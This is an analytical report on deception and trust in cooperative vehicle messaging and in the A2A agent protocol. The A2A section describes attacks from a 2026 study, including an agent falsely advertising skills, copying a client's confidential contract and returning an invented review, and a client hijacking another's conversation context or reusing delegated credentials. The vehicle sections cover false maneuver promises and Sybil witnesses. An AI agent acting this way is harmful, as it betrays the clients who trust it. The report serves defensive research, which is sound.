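The team rated each attack on how easy it is to repeat, how much harm it can do and how hard it is to detect. An attack's overall rating is the one it received on at least two of these criteria, or medium if all three differ. The ratings are expert judgments, and some are debatable. Constant refusal was rated high for harm because it makes traffic less efficient, but a traffic jam counts as medium harm on the team's own scale. If the attack's harm were rated medium, its overall rating would also be medium.

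In the most dangerous example, a malicious car separately asks two vehicles to move into the same space at the same time. Each request seems reasonable by itself, and both vehicles may accept.

Checking a single request for overlapping movements would not expose this deception, because the conflict is between two requests. If both vehicles also broadcast their planned paths, each could discover the conflict before moving. Otherwise, their sensors have to detect the other vehicle in time.

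Constant refusal is hard to prove because honest vehicles also refuse. If honest vehicles in dense traffic turn down half of all requests, one in 32 will refuse five in a row. The count also restarts when a vehicle changes its certificate and identifier. An authority that can link a vehicle's certificates could find the pattern over a longer period, but only if other vehicles report the refusals.

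A vehicle that never answers is even harder to catch, because its silence could mean that it didn't receive the request or doesn't support J3186. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest collecting evidence that the vehicle can take part, such as an earlier request that it approved.

### Checking where a vehicle is

The simplest checks use only the messages themselves. A car that reports a steady 30 m/s should move about 3 meters between beacons sent a tenth of a second apart. A receiver can reject messages that report impossible acceleration, a position inside a building, or a vehicle width that differs from the previous message. But a deceiver can pass all these checks by inventing a car that moves realistically.

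Sensors provide independent evidence for checking a signal. If a beacon places a car 40 meters ahead on a straight, empty road, radar and cameras should detect it. At the blind crossing, however, the building that makes the beacon useful also prevents the receiver from checking it. Sensor readings can also be wrong. Monteuuis and colleagues cite an attack in which a designed pattern made a driving system mistake a vehicle for a pedestrian and so mispredict the vehicle's movement.

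Another car may have a clear view of the disputed position. Suppose three such cars each flag a false vehicle 90% of the time and wrongly flag a real one 1% of the time. If their errors are independent and the receiver rejects any vehicle that at least two of them flag, it will catch 97% of false vehicles and wrongly reject only 0.03% of real ones.

Checking a signal against witness reports works only if the witnesses are separate vehicles. In a Sybil attack, an attacker's false identities could outvote the honest witnesses. A receiver could give more weight to witnesses that its own sensors have detected, or to a trusted roadside camera.

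Most of the defenses that Monteuuis and colleagues propose depend on duplicate information from sensors or honest vehicles, so they recommend that standards leave room for it in messages, even though it takes up radio time. They also suggest that certificates could confirm which sensors and maps a vehicle has. This would help receivers judge what the vehicle can observe, but not whether its reports are true.

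### Why a false plan is harder to check

A receiver with a clear view can check a position report immediately, but a plan describes what a car will do later. Until the time comes to act, a car that intends to follow its announced plan and one that intends to break it can send identical, accurate beacons.

Suppose a car signals that it will slow at 2 m/s² to open a gap but keeps its original speed. If a neighbor can detect a speed difference of 0.5 m/s, it will notice a quarter of a second after the braking should have begun. If it can detect only a 1-meter difference in position, it will need one second. Even a perfect sensor could not expose the false signal before the braking was due to begin.

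Some plans are impossible, such as one that uses a nonexistent lane or requires two cars to occupy the same space. A receiver can reject these in advance with a map and geometric checks. These checks don't detect a feasible plan that the sender doesn't intend to follow.

A car's failure to do what it signaled doesn't prove deception either, since it may have had to brake for a pedestrian or cancel because of a flat tire. In the 2024 highway simulations, 31% of agreed lane changes failed in the lightest traffic and 64% in the heaviest, even though no car sent false signals.

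Suppose one car in a thousand is a deceiver whose agreements always fail, and that failures are independent. After five failures in a row with the same car, the probability that it is a deceiver is about 26% in the lightest traffic and less than 1% in the heaviest. Recording whether the car slowed down as promised is more informative, since other traffic caused most of the failures in the simulations, but even a car that didn't slow down may have had a good reason.

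### False alarms and revoked cars

Monteuuis and colleagues did not measure how often their proposed checks would detect an attack or wrongly flag a car as an attacker. Both rates matter, and so does the share of messages that are false.

A detector's high success rate in a test with many attackers is a poor guide to how it would perform in ordinary traffic, where false messages are rarer. If a detector flags 95% of false messages and 1% of honest ones, about 91% of its flags are correct in a test where one message in ten is false. On a road where one message in 10,000 is false, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. On a busy highway where a car receives 1,200 messages a second, the detector would flag about 12 honest messages every second.

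Waiting for several suspicious messages reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. With a 1% error rate, three messages in a row from an honest car would all be flagged only one time in a million. But real errors often persist. A car with poor satellite reception between tall buildings may report the wrong position for many seconds, and every message it sends during that time may look suspicious.

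Revoking a car's certificates has more serious consequences than ignoring one message. If an authority revokes them by mistake, a driver at a blind crossing may get no warning that the car is approaching. Attackers could try to cause such mistakes by submitting false reports, so the authority also has to check the evidence from witnesses.

When the J3186 assessment appeared in 2022, ETSI's work on misbehavior detection specified checks for beacons and hazard warnings but not for maneuver messages. Monteuuis and colleagues expected some of these checks, such as the one for implausible speeds, to work for maneuver messages too.

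### Breaking no rules in A2A

A receiver can't detect a violation if the standard doesn't prohibit the harmful act. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps in version 1.0 of A2A. It assumes that every participant, including the attacker, follows all the rules and recommendations and uses every optional protection, such as signed Agent Cards.

Their system works in three stages:

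1. Language models turn the specification into 929 short statements and check them against the original text.
2. The system uses these to build a map of the protocol, with 37 states that an exchange can be in and 76 ways to move between them.
3. A model searches the map for permitted sequences of steps that violate one of the protocol's security goals. Another pass tries to disprove each result, and the researchers review those that remain.

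Five searches produced 17 possible weaknesses. The automated check rejected one. Of the other 16, the researchers confirmed 11, rejected four and found that one was a duplicate. The reported precision of 73.3% is the 11 confirmed weaknesses divided by the 15 they confirmed or rejected.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with the share of real weaknesses found. This score implies that the system found every real weakness, but the researchers could count only those among the system's own candidates, so it may have missed others. The reviewers had also built the system, so an independent review would be stronger evidence.

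The map seems to have been important. In two runs with the specification but no map, Claude Opus 4.6 produced nine possible attacks, and all nine failed the same checks because existing rules already prevented them.

These are the 11 confirmed weaknesses:

| Stage of the exchange | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies its advertised skills; the rules for trusting its signing key are incomplete |
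| Starting a task | A client can enter another client's conversation context |
| Carrying out a task | Updates can continue after a client loses access; results sent in pieces lack adequate integrity checks; simultaneous requests can interfere; servers may send notifications to an unverified address |
| Waiting for input or permission | An agent can gain excessive permissions; the original requester's identity is lost; agents can wait for each other in a circle; a paused task has no time limit |

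**Self-declared skills.** An agent writes the list of skills on its own card. An agent that falsely claims to review confidential contracts can copy a contract a client sends it and return an invented review without causing a protocol error. Signing the card doesn't verify the skills listed on it.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent organizations sign attestations for an agent's particular skills. The client would get those organizations' keys from a source it already trusts and check the attestation before sending sensitive work. This would make the signing organization accountable for the claim, but it would not show that the agent performs well or honestly on the client's own task.

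**Unprotected contexts.** A2A uses a context ID to group related tasks so that an agent can remember the conversation. In the Riverside Hall booking, the ID was "spring-dinner". The specification requires servers to control access to tasks but not to contexts. Another authenticated client that knows the ID can start a task in the same context. The agent may then reveal details of the first client's plans, or later rely on false information that the second client added.

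An unpredictable ID would make this harder, but the ID could still leak. The proposed remedy is for the server to record who created each context and reject anyone the owner has not authorized. A server can already do this, but A2A doesn't require it.

**Identity lost in delegation.** Suppose an employee's planning agent delegates to an events agent, which delegates to a caterer's agent. The caterer's agent asks for access to a payment account, and the request passes back through the chain. The request appears to the employee to come from the planning agent. A2A gives the employee no standard way to verify which agent made it or how many others are involved.

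If the credential passes through the events agent, that agent can keep and reuse it. Sending it directly to the agent that needs it would be safer, but the protocol doesn't identify that agent. Lotfi and colleagues recommend a signed record of the original requester and every agent in the chain. They also recommend restricting each credential to one service and one holder, so that an intermediary can't reuse it.

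The team checked these three weaknesses with formal models, using software to search for sequences of events that break a stated rule. In each model, the software found such a sequence under A2A's existing protections, and the proposed changes prevented it. The researchers did not attack working agents, so the study doesn't show how many A2A services are vulnerable in practice.

They reported the two weaknesses they considered most severe, context and delegation, to the A2A project. According to their paper, the project's Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with them to address both in the specification.

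Some other agent protocols have received less scrutiny. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) notes that Agora, which lets agents write their own message formats, assumes that agents cooperate and defines no explicit attacker model.

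## When acting on a signal makes agents safer

Detectors miss some false messages and flag some honest ones, so an agent often has to decide whether to act on a signal that may be untrue. At the unmarked junction, suppose a vehicle receives the message "I will yield". The message is false with probability *q*, in which case the sender goes. With the junction game's payoffs of 1 for crossing, −9 for a collision and 0 for waiting, going is worth 1 − 10*q* on average, so it beats waiting only if *q* is below 0.1. More generally, if trusting a true message brings a gain *g* and trusting a false one brings a loss *L*, the receiver should act on the message only if

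*q* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the penalty for a collision is 999 instead of 9, the threshold falls to 0.001. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) measure this penalty in seconds of a person's time, and expect people to equate a real collision with losing millions of seconds. If a collision is equivalent to losing a million seconds and waiting takes five, the threshold is about five in a million.

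Why a signal is false doesn't affect this calculation. A driver who meant to yield and then changed their mind causes the same crash as one who lied, so *q* has to include honest mistakes and abandoned plans.

The message "I am going" has a much looser threshold. If it is false and the receiver waits, the receiver loses only a turn worth 1. Ignoring the message is better only if it is false more than 90% of the time, or more than 99.9% of the time if a collision would lose the receiver 999. With a collision loss that large, a receiver can sensibly heed a warning that is usually false but should reject a promise that fails once in a hundred times.

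Sensors can raise the threshold for promises. Suppose the receiver watches the other vehicle as it enters the junction and can stop safely 90% of the time when the promise is false. The average loss from a false promise then falls from 999 to about 100, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

### Adding caution but never removing it

These thresholds suggest the design rule that an unverified signal may make an agent more cautious but never less. For example, a vehicle that receives "I am going" waits, but one that receives "I will yield" ignores the message until its own sensors show the other vehicle stopping.

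Current practice for car beacons is close to this rule. Häfner and colleagues explain that no automated maneuver relies on a beacon or warning alone. The car at least checks the warning against its other sensors, for example to confirm that there is a traffic jam ahead.

The rule also applies to shared files. An agent that receives "I am editing the price file" can wait or work on something else. If it receives "I have finished", it should still check the file's version before saving.

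But agents that follow the rule give up some of the largest benefits of signaling. For example, a driver may merge into a smaller gap because another car has announced limits on its speed, or a car may enter an intersection at full speed because the manager has reserved its path. Using messages to reduce caution in this way is safe only if the promises are reliable enough to meet the threshold, or if sensors can detect a false one in time.

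### When caution is dangerous

Needless caution can be dangerous on a fast road, although the caution-only rule assumes it does little harm. Suppose a car traveling at 30 m/s receives a false warning and brakes to a stop. A second car is following 30 meters behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. The gap shrinks by the change in speed multiplied by the reaction time, which is 45 meters, so the cars collide. If the first car slows by only 4 m/s, the gap shrinks by 6 meters.

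A warning should therefore meet a stricter test before it triggers an emergency stop. If a needless reaction causes harm *k* and ignoring a true warning causes harm *L*, reacting reduces expected harm only if the probability that the warning is false is below *L* / (*L* + *k*). If *L* is 999 and *k* is 1 for a gentle slowdown, the limit is 99.9%. If *k* is 100 for a hard stop because of the danger from behind, the limit is 91%, so at least one warning in 11 has to be true.

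Automated cars already cause harm by braking for things that aren't there, though the false information comes from their own sensors and software. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that such braking was still injuring Zoox test drivers in July 2026. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo made the mistake, it was almost always too cautious. One, for example, stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

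More informative warnings could help cars choose a proportionate response. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Know What, Know Why* that brief roadside warnings make drivers too cautious because they don't explain the danger. In their system, a roadside camera detects the obstruction and the message describes it. In a field demonstration, drivers could see pedestrians hidden behind an obstacle, and simulated traffic had fewer unnecessary slowdowns than with ordinary warnings. An image also gives the receiver something to check, although an attacker could fake that too.

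Caution can also stop traffic. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van in San Francisco. The van was apparently blocking their lane, and they would not cross a double solid line to pass it. In an earlier incident in the city, two Waymos seemed to have touched and gone into emergency mode, and a third stopped several feet away. *Not the Waymo standoff* (Weedston, 2025) reports that the three cars prevented residents from driving away from their homes.

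Neither case involved a false signal. But cars with the same software tend to react the same way, so one false hazard message could stop a whole line of them. A time limit on each warning would help, as would letting a car proceed slowly once its sensors show a clear road.

### Taking advantage of a vehicle that always yields

Under the caution-only rule, a vehicle can go first at every junction by sending "I am going", whether or not it has priority. A driver who expects the other vehicle to brake can do the same without sending anything.

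*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studied this in an online game. Each participant met a virtual self-driving car at a one-lane bridge 20 times and earned more money for crossing sooner. Whichever car started closer to the bridge had the right of way. In the control group, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. Of the 18 participants in this group, 16 went first at least once when the self-driving car had the right of way, and all 16 did so again. One explained that the other car was "completely submissive".

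For a second group, the self-driving car honked when a participant took its turn, then retaliated in the next round by blocking the bridge for about 18 seconds. This limited the participant's pay for that round to 2 cents, compared with a maximum of 13. Of the 31 participants who took the car's turn once, 17 took it again.

The punishment worked partly because participants met the same car in every round. On a real road, the offender may be gone before the car can respond, and a car that deliberately blocks a bridge also delays everyone behind it. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

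Soni and Fox tested another remedy, in which yielding is likely but never certain. Their small vehicle and a pedestrian approached the same point, and the vehicle repeatedly chose whether to slow down. It became more likely to slow down as they got closer, but there was always some chance it would keep going. In theory, a chance of just over one in a thousand is enough if the penalty for a collision is 999.

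In tests with 27 people who each made 20 crossings, the vehicle won 43% of the contested encounters. This doesn't show how well the method would work on a street, because the experimenters adjusted the vehicle's starting position after each crossing to keep the contests close. They also limited its speed to 0.2 m/s and didn't test a vehicle that always yielded for comparison. The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were only about as bad as a three-second delay.

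A passenger in the vehicle could cut its power, and did so in three emergencies. The pedestrians later said that they had been testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection. Guaranteeing pedestrians' safety can therefore encourage them to act more aggressively. But deliberately programming a car to risk hitting people would be hard to defend. Soni and Fox suggest that a milder penalty, such as the car coming uncomfortably close, might be enough.

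Waymo has made its cars more assertive, according to WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). One pedestrian described a Waymo that began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it.

### Do drivers cut in front of automated cars?

Data from real roads suggest that drivers leave less room when cutting in front of automated cars than human-driven ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are exploiting the automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles.

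| Measure | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 meters | 9.57 meters |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 meters | 9.25 meters |
| Gaps under 10 meters | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 meters | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers left the Waymo smaller gaps on average, but fewer of the most dangerous ones. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers may be taking advantage of the Waymo's caution, while others may have correctly judged that it brakes reliably. They also interpret the higher speed of the cars that cut in front of the Waymo as evidence that drivers were exploiting it. But those cars were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap would usually have been growing, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

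Other studies disagree about whether people treat automated cars differently. Two earlier experiments cited by *In the driver's mind* (2024) found that drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars, but both had told participants how the cars behaved. Experiments that gave no such information found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own test of overtaking. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a study in which only drivers who trusted the technology followed automated cars more closely. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* surveyed pedestrians, who mostly reported being more careful around automated vehicles.

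If expectations explain these differences, exploitation could increase as more people learn how the cars behave. A light or radio message that identifies a car as automated might speed this up.

### Warnings that make drivers less careful

A true warning can also make roads more dangerous if drivers come to rely on it. *Information Design for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, by Gould and Brown, shows how this could happen in a mathematical model of hazard warnings sent between vehicles.

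In the model, many drivers use a single road, and each chooses to drive carefully or recklessly. A careful driver avoids any accident ahead, but loses 1 unit of utility to the delay if there isn't one. A reckless driver loses no time, but loses *r* units if there is an accident. Accidents become more likely as more people drive recklessly. Some cars have radios that may detect an accident and warn other equipped cars, and the system's designer chooses what share of these warnings drivers see.

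If *P* is the probability of an accident, the expected loss is *rP* from driving recklessly and 1 − *P* from driving carefully. Reckless driving is better when *P* is below 1/(1 + *r*). This is the earlier trust threshold with a gain of 1 and a loss of *r*.

In one of Gould and Brown's examples, *r* is 3, so the threshold is 25%. The accident probability is 10% if everyone drives carefully and rises steadily to 40% if everyone is reckless. Radios are in 90% of cars and detect 81% of accidents, with no false warnings. The paper gives the accident probabilities in the first two rows of this table, and the other figures follow from its equations:

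| Warnings that drivers see | Accident probability | Average cost per driver | Who drives recklessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.75 | Half of all drivers |
| 40% | 33% | 0.67 | Nearly all equipped drivers who see no warning |
| All | 30% | 0.23 | All equipped drivers who see no warning |

Drivers equipped with radios slow down when they see a warning but drive more recklessly when they don't. Gould and Brown, in *Information Design Under Uncertainty for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication*, explain that drivers who are used to warnings may wrongly assume that the road is safe when they don't receive one. In the second row, an equipped driver who sees no warning faces an accident risk of 25%, the same as before. Drivers without radios face a risk of 33% and have to drive carefully.

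In the last row, accidents are more frequent than with no warnings, but the average cost is much lower because equipped drivers rarely slow down unnecessarily and stay out of most of the accidents that happen. A designer would hide every warning to minimize accidents but show them all to minimize this cost.

*Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) corrects an error in how the original model calculates accident risk. The correction doesn't affect this example because the risk rises in a straight line. In the corrected model, putting radios in more cars can still increase accidents. This never happens if the designer shows the best share of warnings at each level of adoption, and that share is always none or all. But the designer would need to know how drivers respond, and hiding a known accident from a driver would be hard to justify.

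Gould and Brown's result depends heavily on the numbers. An accident probability of 25% is far too high for an ordinary trip, and a serious crash is far more than three times as bad as a needless delay. But with *r* at 20 and different assumptions about the road and the radios, showing all warnings still raises the accident probability, from 10% to about 14%. If the risk stays below 1/(1 + *r*) even when everyone is reckless, though, nobody can become more reckless, and Liu and colleagues' results imply that showing every warning is best. The model also assumes that drivers calculate these risks correctly, and none of these papers tests it on real drivers.

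The model's drivers drive faster when they receive no warning, but developers can prevent an automated car from doing so. Suppose the equipped cars in the example are automated. Half of them drive recklessly when there is no warning, as before the radios were introduced, but all of them slow down after one. The accident probability then falls from 25% to about 22.5%. Even if every driver without a radio responds to the safer road by driving recklessly, the probability rises only to about 24%.

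Design decisions could still bring the effect back. A company might shorten following distances because its cars now receive warnings, or train its driving software in simulations where no warning usually means a clear road. Developers who want to apply the caution-only rule therefore also have to ensure that a car doesn't drive less cautiously because it has received no warning.

### Vehicles that send nothing

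Silence is especially unreliable when few vehicles have radios. Coverage grows with the square of adoption, so 10% adoption covers only 1% of encounters. Radios in 2.5 million American cars would cover one encounter in 10,000, according to *V2V vs. the paths to a successful networked technology (Part 1)*.

Suppose a car approaches a blind crossing where there is a 20% chance that another vehicle is coming. It receives no beacon. If every equipped vehicle's beacon gets through, the remaining risk depends on adoption:

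| Adoption | Both vehicles equipped | Only one equipped | Chance that a vehicle is coming despite the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 0.25% |

With a collision penalty of 9, an agent that hears no signal would be justified in going at 90% adoption, because the remaining risk is below 10%. With a penalty of 999, adoption would have to exceed 99.6%, and even then a single blocked or broken radio could cause a crash.

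Vehicles equipped with radios may achieve more if they operate in the same places. Suppose 10% of all cars have radios, and those cars all drive in a district with a fifth of the traffic. Half of the cars there are equipped, so both vehicles have radios in 25% of local encounters and 5% of encounters overall, five times as many as if the equipped cars were spread evenly. A trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, similarly recruited people who worked together so that they would meet more often. Concentrating vehicles this way could help a robotaxi fleet, but even with a high local adoption rate, it still wouldn't be safe to rely on the absence of a signal.

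Häfner and colleagues describe several ways to handle vehicles that can't take part in cooperative maneuvers. Equipped cars can treat them as obstacles and plan around them, or roadside cameras can detect them and broadcast their positions and speeds. Carmakers could also install the hardware in advance and switch on the feature once enough cars have it. Separate lanes would let equipped cars cooperate sooner, but would take space from other drivers and probably cause traffic jams at first.

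Regulators can also encourage adoption by tying right of way to broadcasting, as the FAA has proposed for aircraft that meet drones. But many pedestrians and cyclists will never carry a transmitter, so even if every car has a radio, cars will still need other ways to detect them.
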